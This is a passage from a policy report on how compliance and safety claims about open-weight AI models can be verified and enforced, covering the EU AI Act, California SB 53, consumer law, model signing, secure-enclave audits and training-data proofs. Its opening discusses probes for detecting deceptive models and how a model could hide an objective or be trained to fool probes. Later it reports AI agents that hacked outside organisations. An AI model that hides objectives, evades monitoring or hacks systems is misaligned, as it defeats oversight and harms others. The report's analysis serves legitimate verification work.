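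For hidden properties, Seth and Sankarapu want tests to include evidence from inside the model. They propose using probes, which are simple classifiers used to detect a property from the model's internal activity, disabling internal components to see whether the behaviour changes, and comparing the model before and after its safety training. They cite work in which probes caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Even at that accuracy, if one answer in a thousand were deceptive, only about one alarm in eleven would be genuine.

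Both work for Lexsi Labs, a company in this field, and a rule that required such evidence could bring business to companies like it. They are fairly open about the weaknesses of their proposal, however, and reply to five objections. Three of these matter most for open weights:

- **Better behavioural tests may be enough, as they are for aircraft.** Seth and Sankarapu reply that engineers understand how aircraft fail, and physics limits what an aircraft can do. Nobody has comparable knowledge of advanced AI models.
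- **Evidence from inside a model may be just as fragile.** A probe can give the right answer for the wrong reason, and a developer could train a model to look good to the probe. They call this the strongest objection and answer that three independent kinds of evidence are harder to fool than one. But all three could still miss the same well-hidden property, so this reply is only partly convincing.
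- **Developers could control how a model is used instead of proving what it is like inside.** They reply that control limits the risk only while people follow the agreed procedures. For open weights this objection is weaker still, because the developer can't make a downloader follow any procedure.

Their claim about what laws require is also too strong, at least for the AI Act. Article 55 doesn't require proof that a hidden objective is absent. The argument applies better to developers and buyers who treat a good test result as such proof.

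Seth and Sankarapu complain that independent checkers rarely get to look inside a model. Open weights remove that obstacle, since anyone can inspect them and nobody needs a secure facility to protect them. Interpreting the weights is still difficult, and checkers may need more than the weights. In one experiment that Seth and Sankarapu cite, teams with tools for examining a model's internals were better at uncovering a hidden objective than a team without access to the training data. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the tools from the effect of the data. If the data made much of the difference, fully open models will be easier to check for hidden objectives than models with open weights and secret data.

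### What a checker needs for each claim

The table applies to a file that nobody has altered since the developer described it. It excludes claims about filters on a developer's own service, which a checker can test only through that service.

| Claim | What a checker needs | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| "It refuses 96.6% of the prompts in these tests" | The weights alone | Other kinds of task can give a very different rate |
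| "It scores 75% on this coding test" | The weights alone | Memorised answers can raise the score |
| "It can carry out this simulated attack" | The weights alone | Success in a simulation may not carry over to defended networks |
| "It stayed below this danger level in the further training we tried" | The weights alone, for a fresh attempt | A later, better attempt may succeed |
| "We removed pages from websites that opted out" | Training records | The records must match the actual training run |
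| "We filtered dangerous texts from the training data" | Training records | The weights can show missing knowledge but not why it is missing |
| "Training took fewer than 10^25 operations" | Training records | The weights show the model's size but not how much text it processed |
| "It has no hidden objective" | Not checkable at present | A model that hides the objective can pass the same tests |
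| "It never deceives its users" | Not checkable at present | One example can refute it, but no number of honest answers can confirm it |
| "No further training can make it dangerous" | Not checkable at present | Nobody can try every method, including future ones |

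## Penalties for false claims and whom they reach

A developer can get into legal trouble over compliance by breaking a duty or by making a false statement about it, and different laws cover these two wrongs. A developer that has no copyright policy and keeps quiet about it only breaks the duty, while one that has a policy but falsely says an outside body approved it only makes a false statement. The threat of a penalty can deter a false claim on a model card only if a law covers the statement, somebody is likely to enforce that law, and the penalty costs the developer more than the claim brings in.

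### What the AI Act punishes

The AI Office has sole authority to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), so national AI regulators can't step in if it does nothing. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three powers that build on one another:

1. Under Article 91, the AI Office can demand documents and information from a provider.
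2. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if that information is insufficient or its scientific panel warns of a systemic risk. The provider must give access to the model, including source code if asked.
3. Under Article 93, it can require the provider to meet its duties or reduce a risk. In extreme cases it can have the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

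For open weights, Article 91 is the most useful of these because it covers training records that only the developer holds. A recall order is much weaker than it sounds because it can't remove copies people have already downloaded.

The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies once turnover exceeds €500 million. The European Commission's *Article 101* allows a fine if the provider intentionally or negligently broke the Act's rules, failed to answer a request properly, ignored a measure under Article 93, or refused access for an evaluation. An answer that is "incorrect, incomplete or misleading" counts as a failure to answer properly. Christoph gives a lower maximum for such answers, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, but Article 101 sets the same maximum for all four grounds. His figures look like those for giving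 misleading information to national authorities, which appear in a different article, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XII*.

None of the four grounds for fines in Article 101 mentions statements to the public. If a developer writes "AI Act compliant" on a model card but has no copyright policy, the Commission can fine it for the missing policy but not for the false claim. If the developer has a policy and falsely says that independent lawyers approved it, Article 101 offers no obvious basis for a fine.

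The Act does cover some false statements indirectly. A developer that leaves a major source out of its public summary has arguably breached Article 53, which requires the summary to be "sufficiently detailed". The AI Office can also use Article 91 to ask a developer whether a public claim is true. If a developer had announced that it removed every page from websites that had opted out, but had made exceptions, it would have to admit them or risk a fine for a misleading answer. Asking would take little effort and would hold developers to the claims in their model cards, although readers would learn the answer only if the AI Office or the developer published it.

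### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to send them. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models got additional questions about their safety duties. The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other developers' models. The whistleblower channel may matter most for claims about training data, since employees are often the only people who know that such a claim is false.

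On 1 September the Commission confirmed that it had written to more than 30 companies. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), an AFP report, describes the requests as a step before a possible formal investigation. According to Euractiv, if a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request, and the company then risks a fine.

The Commission has not named the recipients, so nobody can say for certain which developers of open-weight models were among them. There are some strong hints:

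- Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had contacted developers that had not published a training summary or had not answered informal questions about copyright. The missing summaries that researchers have listed include those for open-weight models from OpenAI and IBM.
- A spokesman said the recipients were in the US, Europe and Asia, as Borak reported. In August, researchers had found a summary from only one Chinese provider.
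- The requests went mainly to companies that were not already in informal contact with the AI Office, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

Chinese developers of open-weight models fit this description well, so some probably received a request. By early December, Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek had all published summaries. The requests may have prompted the summaries, but the developers could also have been working on them already.

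In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the EU as "investigating" OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents had hacked outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's summary of that article, *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), makes clear that this again meant requests for information. The AI Office had judged the documents that the two companies volunteered insufficient. Neither request was about a compliance claim or an open-weight model. Public reports up to early December mention no formal case or fine against any provider.

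In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, Soares (2026) quotes Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group on AI risk, who called the requests a necessary first step but not enough to enforce the Act. Soares also reports that the Commission has admitted OpenAI failed to file a required report on an incident in May, when the company's models interacted with the software site RubyGems. That failure began before the AI Office could issue fines, so it is a poor test of how strict the office will be.

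Four months without a fine under the AI Act doesn't show that none will come. Christoph compares the Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of that law taking effect for large platforms, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year.

But the AI Office has far fewer people for the job. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. That is roughly one person for each company that received a request. Christoph cites a recommendation of at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

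The Commission has also said it will trust signatories of the Code of Practice more and send more requests to developers that haven't signed. This saves effort if signatories behave better, but it gives a company that intends to ignore the Code a reason to sign it.

### California's ban on false statements

California punishes some false safety claims directly. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, covers "frontier developers", defined as anyone who has trained or started to train a model with more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that describes how they manage catastrophic risk.

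The text in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* contains two bans:

- When a frontier developer describes the catastrophic risk from its frontier models, or how it manages that risk, it may not say anything materially false or misleading.
- The same applies when a large frontier developer describes whether it has implemented or complied with its own framework.

The second ban covers the kind of compliance claim that the AI Act leaves out. Both bans exempt statements made in good faith only if they were also reasonable under the circumstances, so sincerity alone is no defence. A developer that never checked its claim could struggle to show that making it was reasonable.

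"Catastrophic risk" covers only a single incident in which a model contributes materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have done one of a few specified things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. A false claim that a model can't help anyone make a biological weapon falls within this definition if the model is large enough, but a false claim about opt-outs or a bare "AI Act compliant" falls well outside it.

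SB 53 covers open weights, because "deploying" a model includes making it available for others to modify or copy. A developer would take a legal risk by advertising the safeguards in its open-weight model as a reliable barrier to weapons development. Developers know that people can remove such safeguards cheaply, so the statement would be hard to defend as reasonable.

Legislators weakened the bill considerably before passing it. Among other changes, they added the good-faith exception, removed independent audits that would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The penalty applies to each violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it, according to PolicyRisk's *SB 53*. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is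 0.2% of a year's revenue. Such a company might make a false claim to win a single contract worth more than the penalty, even if it were certain to be punished.

The penalty clause also has a gap, because it covers only large frontier developers (Counsel Stack, *California § 22757.15*, 2025). SB 53 prohibits a smaller company that trains a model above the compute threshold from making false statements about catastrophic risk, but it sets no fine if the company does so.

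The compute threshold exempts far more developers. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. If those figures include all the training that the law counts, a model can be among the best in the world without being a "frontier model" under California law. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if it had trained even one model above the threshold. But the first ban would not obviously cover a false statement about the risks of a Claude model below the threshold, because that model would not be one of Anthropic's frontier models.

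Open-weight models are even less likely to qualify. By the usual rule of thumb, Large 4 would reach SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations only after training on about 340 trillion tokens, ten times as many as it would need to cross the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The EU can also designate a model below its threshold as posing systemic risk, but SB 53 has no such option. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, but only the legislature can make them.

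### Consumer law in the EU

The EU's general ban on misleading advertising fills part of the gap in the AI Act. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 has a blacklist of practices that are unlawful in all circumstances, so an authority doesn't have to show that anyone was misled. Several entries fit model cards closely. A trader may not:

- claim to have signed a code of conduct when it hasn't
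- display a quality mark without the necessary authorisation
- claim that a public or private body has approved its product when none has.

A developer that falsely claimed that it had signed the Code of Practice, or that the AI Office had approved its model, would probably break these rules if it was selling to consumers. A breach would be much harder to show for the Apertus project's file with "EU_Code_of_Practice" in its name, because the institute had ticked the box saying it had not signed.

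Signing a code and then ignoring it can also be unlawful. Under the directive, this is misleading if the trader advertises that it is bound by the code, the commitment is firm and verifiable, and the breach could affect a consumer's decision. Hardly anything in the Paris Call is firm enough. A signatory would be at greater risk of breaking the law if it promised to respect website opt-outs under the Code's Copyright chapter, advertised its signature, and then ignored the opt-outs.

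Authorities can require a trader to produce evidence for a factual claim, and may treat the claim as false if the evidence is missing or inadequate. This rule is powerful for claims about training data because the developer would have to show that it had removed opted-out pages, so a consumer authority wouldn't have to find one in a secret dataset.

From 27 September 2026, Directive 2024/825 extends the blacklist by banning traders from displaying a sustainability label unless it comes from a public authority or from a certification scheme with independent monitoring. The definition covers labels about environmental or social characteristics, and the preamble's examples of social characteristics include respect for human rights and ethical commitments. A home-made "ethical AI" or "green AI" badge could therefore be unlawful, but a badge that said only "secure" or "AI Act compliant" would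 probably not count as a sustainability label.

Another new entry, which could matter more for compliance claims, bans presenting something the law requires of every product in a category as a distinctive feature of one's own. The drafters were thinking of companies that advertise a product as free of a chemical that is already illegal. A provider that puts "AI Act compliant" in large letters on a sales page, implying that rival models don't have to comply, seems to be doing something similar. If so, the claim could be unlawful even when it is true. A plain statement in the documentation that the provider has met Article 53 should be safe, because it doesn't present compliance as distinctive.

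These rules protect consumers, few of whom will download a model that needs eight data-centre processors. They apply most clearly when a developer advertises a chatbot or app built on its model. When several countries pursue a case together, the maximum fine under these rules must be at least 4% of the trader's turnover in those countries. For claims aimed only at businesses, EU law sets a weaker minimum standard and leaves more to national law.

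### Deception law in the United States

US federal law has no comparable blacklist, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans deceptive practices in general. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead people acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choice. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive, and it expects companies to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it.

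The FTC has already used this power in dozens of cases against companies that falsely claimed to take part in Safe Harbor or Privacy Shield, two former programmes under which US companies certified their own compliance with European privacy principles. Many of these cases were easy to prove because the company's name was missing from a public list or its certification had lapsed. A false claim to have signed the Code of Practice would be equally easy to prove.

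Claims about training data are harder to disprove, but the FTC can compel a company to produce records. In December 2024 it accused IntelliVision, which makes facial-recognition software, of claiming to have trained its software on millions of faces when it had used images of only about 100,000 people. The company settled and agreed not to make such misrepresentations. This outcome is typical of a first offence. The FTC usually can't fine a company for an ordinary deceptive claim unless the company has already broken an earlier order, so a company may face little more than lawyers' fees and bad publicity for its first false claim.

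CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) that the FTC was investigating possible consumer-protection violations and had demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI. The documents demanded reportedly include some on the companies' safeguards. Axios reported later that month that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and from people at other AI companies. If the FTC decides that a company's public safety claims didn't match its practice, the case could show how much evidence developers need before they make such claims. So far the FTC has announced no finding against either company.

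### A listed company, a university and a foreign firm

The same false claim can bring large penalties for one developer and none for another. In the table, the listed company sells products in Europe and the US, the university gives its model away, and the foreign firm has no assets in the EU or the US.

| Law | Listed company | University | Foreign firm without assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Fine of up to 3% of turnover for a breach or a misleading answer | Up to €15 million, if the Act covers the project | The same fine on paper, but hard to collect |
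| SB 53 | Up to $1 million per violation, if it meets the compute and revenue thresholds | Almost certainly none, because its models take too little compute | The same as for the company, but hard to collect |
| EU consumer law | Applies to claims aimed at consumers | Applies only if the university acts as a trader | Applies if the firm targets EU consumers, but hard to enforce |
| US deception law | Applies | Mostly outside the FTC's reach | Can apply if US consumers suffer, but hard to enforce |

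A listed company has the most to lose, and investors can also sue it if they bought shares because of a materially false statement. A company like Amazon would therefore take a bigger legal risk than a smaller rival by putting the same false claim on a model card. This is a modest reason to believe its specific claims more readily, but little reason to believe its vague ones, which its lawyers have probably worded so that nobody can prove them false.

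A university's exposure to penalties depends largely on whether the release is a commercial activity. The AI Act's definition of a provider, quoted by artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes public bodies and covers free models, so a university isn't exempt just because it is public or charges nothing. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2013 that a public health insurer in Germany could be a trader under consumer law, so a public university might be one too, at least when it competes for users. In the US, the FTC's authority over corporations is largely limited to those that operate for profit. Embarrassment is probably a bigger risk to a university than fines, and its researchers also have reputations to protect.

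The foreign firm breaks the same rules as the listed company, but a regulator may find no assets to seize. If the firm qualifies for the AI Act's open-source exemption, it doesn't have to appoint a representative in the EU, so the AI Office has no local contact.

### Whether anyone can enforce the rules for open models

Cerqueira Da Costa (2026), in *Free, Open, and Untouchable?*, argues that the EU cannot enforce its rules on many open-source developers. Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify for the exemption and whether they are below the compute threshold, and regulators lack the means to check. Even if a regulator finds a breach, it has little leverage, because a developer that gives its weights away loses no revenue if the EU bans the model and couldn't withdraw the copies if it wanted to. A company that sells access to a closed model, by contrast, risks losing its European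 customers. Cerqueira Da Costa compares the open-source developers to Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company that has refused to pay about €100 million in fines from five European regulators.

He wrote this in April 2026, before the AI Office had any enforcement powers. The Office can now demand the records it needs to check a compute figure, and misleading it is a separate offence. But a firm that ignores fines can also ignore these demands, so the Clearview comparison still holds for a developer with no business in Europe.

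His examples fit less well. He names DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi as models that operate entirely beyond the EU's reach. Alibaba, which makes Qwen, also owns the shopping site AliExpress, so it clearly has European business to lose. Christoph notes that the Commission has already opened proceedings against AliExpress under the Digital Services Act. Moonshot, which makes Kimi, requires a separate agreement from large commercial users of Kimi K3, so it probably has a financial interest in whether European companies can use the model. DeepSeek has now published at least one training summary. Some developers with little to fear from a European court seem to comply anyway, perhaps because their business customers ask for the paperwork.

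He also reports that only 12% of Chinese open-source models disclose basic training data. He treats this as a failure to meet the Act's definition of open source, which is wrong because the exemption's conditions don't cover training data. Some of those developers may still have to publish a summary of their training data, though not yet for their older models.

The usual reply is that regulators don't have to reach the developer, because they can act on the companies that host, distribute or use its model. Gomes makes a version of this argument and points out that legal responsibility creates incentives that technical safeguards alone do not. The argument is stronger for some of these companies than for others.

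Hosts are easy to find but have few duties under the AI Act. The Commission's guidelines treat the developer that uploads a model as the provider, not the site that hosts it. The Act's duties for distributors concern AI systems, not models, so they don't obviously cover a site that only offers weights. Gomes mentions liability for platforms but cites no law that imposes it. The Digital Services Act is more promising, because a host that learns of illegal content must act quickly or risk becoming liable for it. If a model card falsely claimed official approval, an authority could notify Hugging Face, which might just remove the sentence. That would protect later readers but wouldn't punish the developer.

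Pressure on hosts also works better for large models than for small ones. Regulators can find the data centres and hosting firms that run a model the size of Large 4, but nobody can stop people sharing a model that runs on a laptop.

The reply is strongest for commercial users. Suppose a German company builds a customer-service chatbot on a foreign model and tells consumers that the model is "officially approved under the AI Act". The company has made the claim itself, it has assets in Germany, and an authority can ask it for evidence, so it has good reason to demand evidence from the developer first or leave the claim out. Gomes adds that companies which deploy modified models can be liable under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. This liability is for harm from defective products, not for false claims, but it gives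 companies another reason to test a model before relying on its model card. Gomes concedes that liability does little about misuse by people who aren't running a business.

Regulators also need to know which companies use which models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models are already widespread in the American economy but that much of their use is hard to track. According to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report, US officials have discussed making companies state on their websites which Chinese models they use. The requirement would cover Airbnb, whose customer-service agent runs on Qwen. The officials want to discourage the use of Chinese models, not to check compliance claims, and it is unclear whether the plan will go ahead. Regulators could still use the disclosures to find companies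 to question when a developer abroad doesn't answer.

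## How claims about open weights could be verified and audited

A company that asks for evidence of compliance needs to know whether the evidence applies to the exact file it downloaded, and whether the tests or training records cited are genuine. Engineers have tools for both checks, some in daily use and others only prototypes.

Much of the research on AI audits assumes that the developer wants to keep the model secret. With open weights, an auditor can download the model like anyone else. The secrets left to protect are the test questions and the training data. Test questions lose their value once they leak into training data, and many developers won't show their training data to outsiders.

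### Tying a claim to one file

A hash identifies a file but doesn't show who published it. A digital signature does. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a standard format for signing models from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. It works as follows:

1. Software computes a hash of every file in the release and lists the hashes.
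2. The developer signs the list with a secret key.
3. A downloader computes the hashes again and checks the signature with the matching public key. If anyone has changed a single byte, the check fails.

Signing software is free, and a server can hash a 70-billion-parameter model, about 140 gigabytes, in minutes. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025. Users have been slower to check signatures. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that checking them at download is still manual.

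A signature doesn't show that anything the developer wrote about the file is true. Fields for compliance information were only planned in 2025, but a developer can already put its compliance claim in a text file and sign it together with the weights. Nobody could then attach the signed claim to another model or quietly soften its wording, and the developer would find it hard to deny having made the claim.

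The signature no longer verifies the model once somebody modifies it, and many people download a compressed copy, often made by someone other than the developer. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most popular collections of such copies on Hugging Face. None recorded enough about the software set-up for an outsider to recreate the compressed file exactly and so confirm that it came from the signed original. By comparison, independent rebuilders can recreate over 96% of the packages in Debian, a free operating system.

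Often only a little information is missing. Liu and Tsai tried to recreate eight compressed files from four of the collections. After supplying two settings missing from the model cards, they matched seven of the eight exactly on one common type of processor. People who compress models could therefore fix much of the problem by keeping better records. However, an exact match shows only that the file was compressed from the stated weights in the stated way. A compressed copy still needs its own safety tests, because an attacker can design weights that behave well at full size and badly once compressed.

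### Repeating a published test

A developer that reports a refusal rate can publish everything needed to measure it again: the prompts, the instructions that preceded them, the software versions, the settings and the scoring rule. The model's raw answers are also worth publishing, because they cost nothing extra and let readers see, without running the model, how the developer counted partial answers. Repeating a test of a few thousand prompts on rented hardware would usually cost less than a few hundred dollars, and CAISI has already reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores this way.

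Developers can train on a public test, deliberately or by accident, so an auditor can also write similar questions and keep them secret. To show that it didn't choose the questions to suit a particular result, the auditor can publish a hash of the question file before the model comes out, and the questions themselves when it retires them.

Auditors can keep their test questions secret more easily with open weights. To test a closed model, they have to send the questions to the developer's servers, but with a downloaded model the questions never leave their own machines. But readers can't see the questions either, so they have to trust the auditors' account of the result.

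### Secure hardware that vouches for a result

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose a way to check such a result without revealing the questions. They run the test inside a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer whose memory even the machine's owner can't read or change. The procedure has four steps:

1. The developer and the auditor load the model and the test into the enclave in encrypted form.
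2. The enclave computes hashes of the model, the test code and the questions, and runs the test.
3. The hardware signs a statement that links those hashes to the score, using a key that nobody can extract.
4. The statement goes into a public log, where anyone can check it.

With an open model, an enclave prevents the auditor from reporting a score that the test didn't produce. Its main use with closed models is to protect the developer's weights from the auditor. An enclave could also compress a model and sign a statement linking the new file to the original, which would help with the copies that Liu and Tsai studied. A hosting firm's customers could use one to confirm that the firm is running the model it advertises.

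Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype with a compressed version of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model with eight billion parameters, on ordinary processors in Amazon's cloud. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with 12 cents for the uncompressed model on a graphics processor (GPU). A test of 500,000 tokens would therefore cost an affordable $29 instead of 60 cents, but would take about three days instead of 40 minutes. The compressed model also scored 51% on a test of general knowledge, against 59% for the uncompressed model, so the signed result applied to a weaker model than the original.

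By one estimate, a version of the enclave on secure GPUs could bring the overhead down to about five times the cost of ordinary testing. In 2025 that technology didn't work across several GPUs, which ruled out models too large for one. Readers also have to trust the hardware maker, which in the prototype was Amazon. That would be awkward for a test of Amazon's own model Ergo, though an auditor could repeat the test on another maker's hardware. Even a perfect enclave proves only that a certain test gave a certain score, not that the test was any good.

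### Proving what went into training

The ideal evidence for a claim about training data would be a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a computation was done correctly and reveals nothing else about it. A developer could publish a hash of its dataset and prove that training on that dataset produced the published weights, without revealing the data or requiring anyone to trust a chip.

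Cryptographically proving how a model was trained is far too slow for large models. A method that Abbaszadeh and colleagues published in 2024 took about 15 minutes to prove that one training step was done correctly for a network with ten million parameters. A 70-billion-parameter model is 7,000 times as large, and its training takes hundreds of thousands of steps or more.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) proposed a cheaper approach in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. The developer gives a verifier its data, its code and a series of saved copies of the model from different points in training. The verifier then makes two kinds of check:

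- **Re-running part of the training.** Starting from one saved copy, the verifier trains on the declared data and sees whether the result matches the next saved copy.
- **Looking for traces of recent data.** A model predicts text unusually well just after training on it. If a saved copy shows no such effect for the data it had supposedly just seen, the developer probably trained on something else.

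The method caught many kinds of cheating in experiments on models much smaller than today's largest. Looking for traces takes fairly little computing, but re-running training takes a lot. If a developer trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, the run would take 6.3 × 10^24 operations by the usual rule of thumb, or roughly $9 million of rented computing at plausible 2026 prices. The verifier divides the run into 1,000 segments and picks some at random to repeat. The table shows how well this works if the developer lied about the data in some segments.

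| Segments with false data | Chance of catching it by re-running 3% | Share to re-run for a 95% chance | Approximate cost of that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 1,000 | 96% | 3% | $0.3 million |
| 10 of 1,000 | 26% | 26% | $2.3 million |
| 1 of 1,000 | 3% | 95% | $8 million |

Random re-runs can therefore expose a developer that lied about a tenth of its data, but would probably miss a few forbidden websites. The figures are also optimistic because they assume that a re-run always exposes a false segment. In practice, identical training runs on different hardware produce slightly different weights, and the effect of a small change to the data could be indistinguishable from that variation.

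Any proof of this kind shows which files the developer trained on, but not where the text in them came from. A page from a website that had opted out could still be in the dataset under another address or rewritten by another AI model.

A fully open developer can offer much of this evidence without special technology. If it publishes the data and several copies of the model saved during training, others can search the data and, with enough computing power, re-run part of the training. Re-runs would also make it harder for the developer to pass off a cleaned-up dataset as the one it used.

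Outsiders can sometimes check from the weights alone whether a model was trained from scratch. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes statistical tests of whether two models were trained independently. If a developer says it trained a model from scratch, as Mistral does for Large 4, too close a resemblance to another public model's weights would be evidence against that claim. Finding no resemblance is weaker evidence for the claim, because the tests can only compare the model with others that are available.

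When data is secret, in-person inspection is often more practical than cryptography. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) found that most of the technical methods it reviewed needed years of further research, but that physical access could often replace them. The paper is about governments checking on each other, which is much harder than checking a company's copyright filter. An auditor who reads the filtering logs at the developer's office and interviews the engineers could find many problems for far less than it would cost to re-run the training.

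### How much access an auditor needs

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. They designed the levels for developers whose models are no more than a year behind the state of the art. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Main access | What it can miss | Cost | Readiness, as of January 2026 |
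|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Use of several model versions, and limited internal information | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 | Available |
| AAL-2 | Samples of training logs and data, safety documents, interviews across the company | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Expected by mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | The inside of every model, all training data, computing records, internal messages | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
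| AAL-4 | Tamper-evident records throughout, plus inspections of hardware and buildings | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

Open weights don't fit well into this scale. Anyone who downloads a model can study its internal workings and retrain it, which Brundage and colleagues reserve for AAL-3. But they have none of the internal information from the developer that even AAL-1 requires. A fully open developer comes much closer to AAL-2 because it has already published the data and training records, but an auditor would still need to interview staff and see how they made decisions.

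Open weights make some audit work easier. At AAL-2, auditors of a closed model need statistical methods to confirm that the company is serving customers the model they tested. With open weights, they can compare the hash of the published file with the hash of the file they tested. Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to lapse when a company changes its system, which can happen within days for a hosted model. A published file doesn't change, so findings about it last longer, though they can still go out of date when somebody discovers a better way to misuse the model.

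Confidential evidence still matters for an open-weight model. Brundage and colleagues note that public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. At AAL-2, an auditor can look for such findings in the company's decision records and information about past incidents, neither of which is released with the weights.

Several contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI systems and would get more work if there were more audits. The paper nevertheless acknowledges that an audit at its lowest level, AAL-1, can show little, because the auditor mostly takes the company's statements at face value. An "independently audited" badge would therefore mean almost nothing unless it also gave the level.

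### External evaluators under the Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's Code of Practice, already requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test a systemic-risk model before release. The evaluators should get enough access, information and time. Access can include a version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and the chapter gives 20 business days as suitable for most tests.

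One of two exceptions lets a signatory do without outside evaluators if it looked for them early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model is safe enough to release.

The other exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one. The new model must score no higher on relevant tests of capability, apart from negligible differences, and the signatory must foresee no materially different danger. The earlier model may have been on the market before the Code existed, in which case outsiders may never have evaluated it. A developer moving from closed to open weights should find this exception hard to use. Even if both models are equally capable, people can remove the open model's safeguards, and the chapter lists release strategy and removable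 safeguards as sources of risk.

Signatories must give independent evaluators free access to their models after release. Publishing the weights can count as this access, so developers of open-weight models meet much of the requirement automatically.

The developer chooses its outside evaluators and has to explain the choice to the AI Office. The chapter has no rules on selecting evaluators at random or on who should pay them, so it does little to stop a developer from choosing a lenient one. The evaluators' reports go to the AI Office where confidentiality allows, but readers of the model card may never see them.

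According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), several policy groups, including The Future Society and CeSIA, argued in a November 2026 open letter to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on providers' self-declarations. They said the EU should build the capacity to verify claims about computing use and test results. Members of the European Parliament and researchers such as Stuart Russell also signed the letter.

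Open-weight models would be a sensible place to start because the AI Office can download them and repeat their published tests without the developer's permission. To do this, it needs hardware and more staff than it had when enforcement began. The independent experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had asked for 100 people in the AI safety unit. Computing use is harder to verify because the AI Office would need the developer's records.

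### A worked example with 70 billion parameters

Suppose a company is about to publish Alder-70B, an invented model trained on 15 trillion tokens. Its 6.3 × 10^24 training operations put it below the EU's threshold for systemic risk, so the Code wouldn't require outside evaluators. The company wants readers to believe two claims:

- **Behaviour.** The weight files with the listed hashes, run with the attached settings, refuse at least 95% of dangerous requests of the types described in the attached test.
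- **Data.** The training text contains no page from any website on the attached list.

A voluntary audit scheme, run by a public body or a non-profit, could check them as follows:

1. **Recording the data.** During training, the company sends the scheme a hash of each batch of data. It can't later substitute a cleaned-up dataset without changing the hashes.
2. **Signing.** The company signs the weights, the two claims, the test code and the website list as a single release.
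3. **Applying.** The application appears in a public register before any testing starts, so the company can't hide a failed audit.
4. **Choosing the auditor.** The scheme draws an auditor at random from an approved list, excluding anyone with a financial interest in the company. It pays a fixed fee from a common pool.
5. **Testing behaviour.** The auditor repeats the public test, then tries 1,000 secret requests of the same types. If the true refusal rate is 95%, chance alone will usually put the score between 93.6% and 96.4%, so the auditor rejects the claim only below 93.6%.
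6. **Searching the data.** The auditor searches the training text at the company's premises and checks it against the hashes. If the company refuses access, the register records the refusal.
7. **Re-testing.** A second auditor repeats one audit in five, chosen at random. The first auditor doesn't know which.
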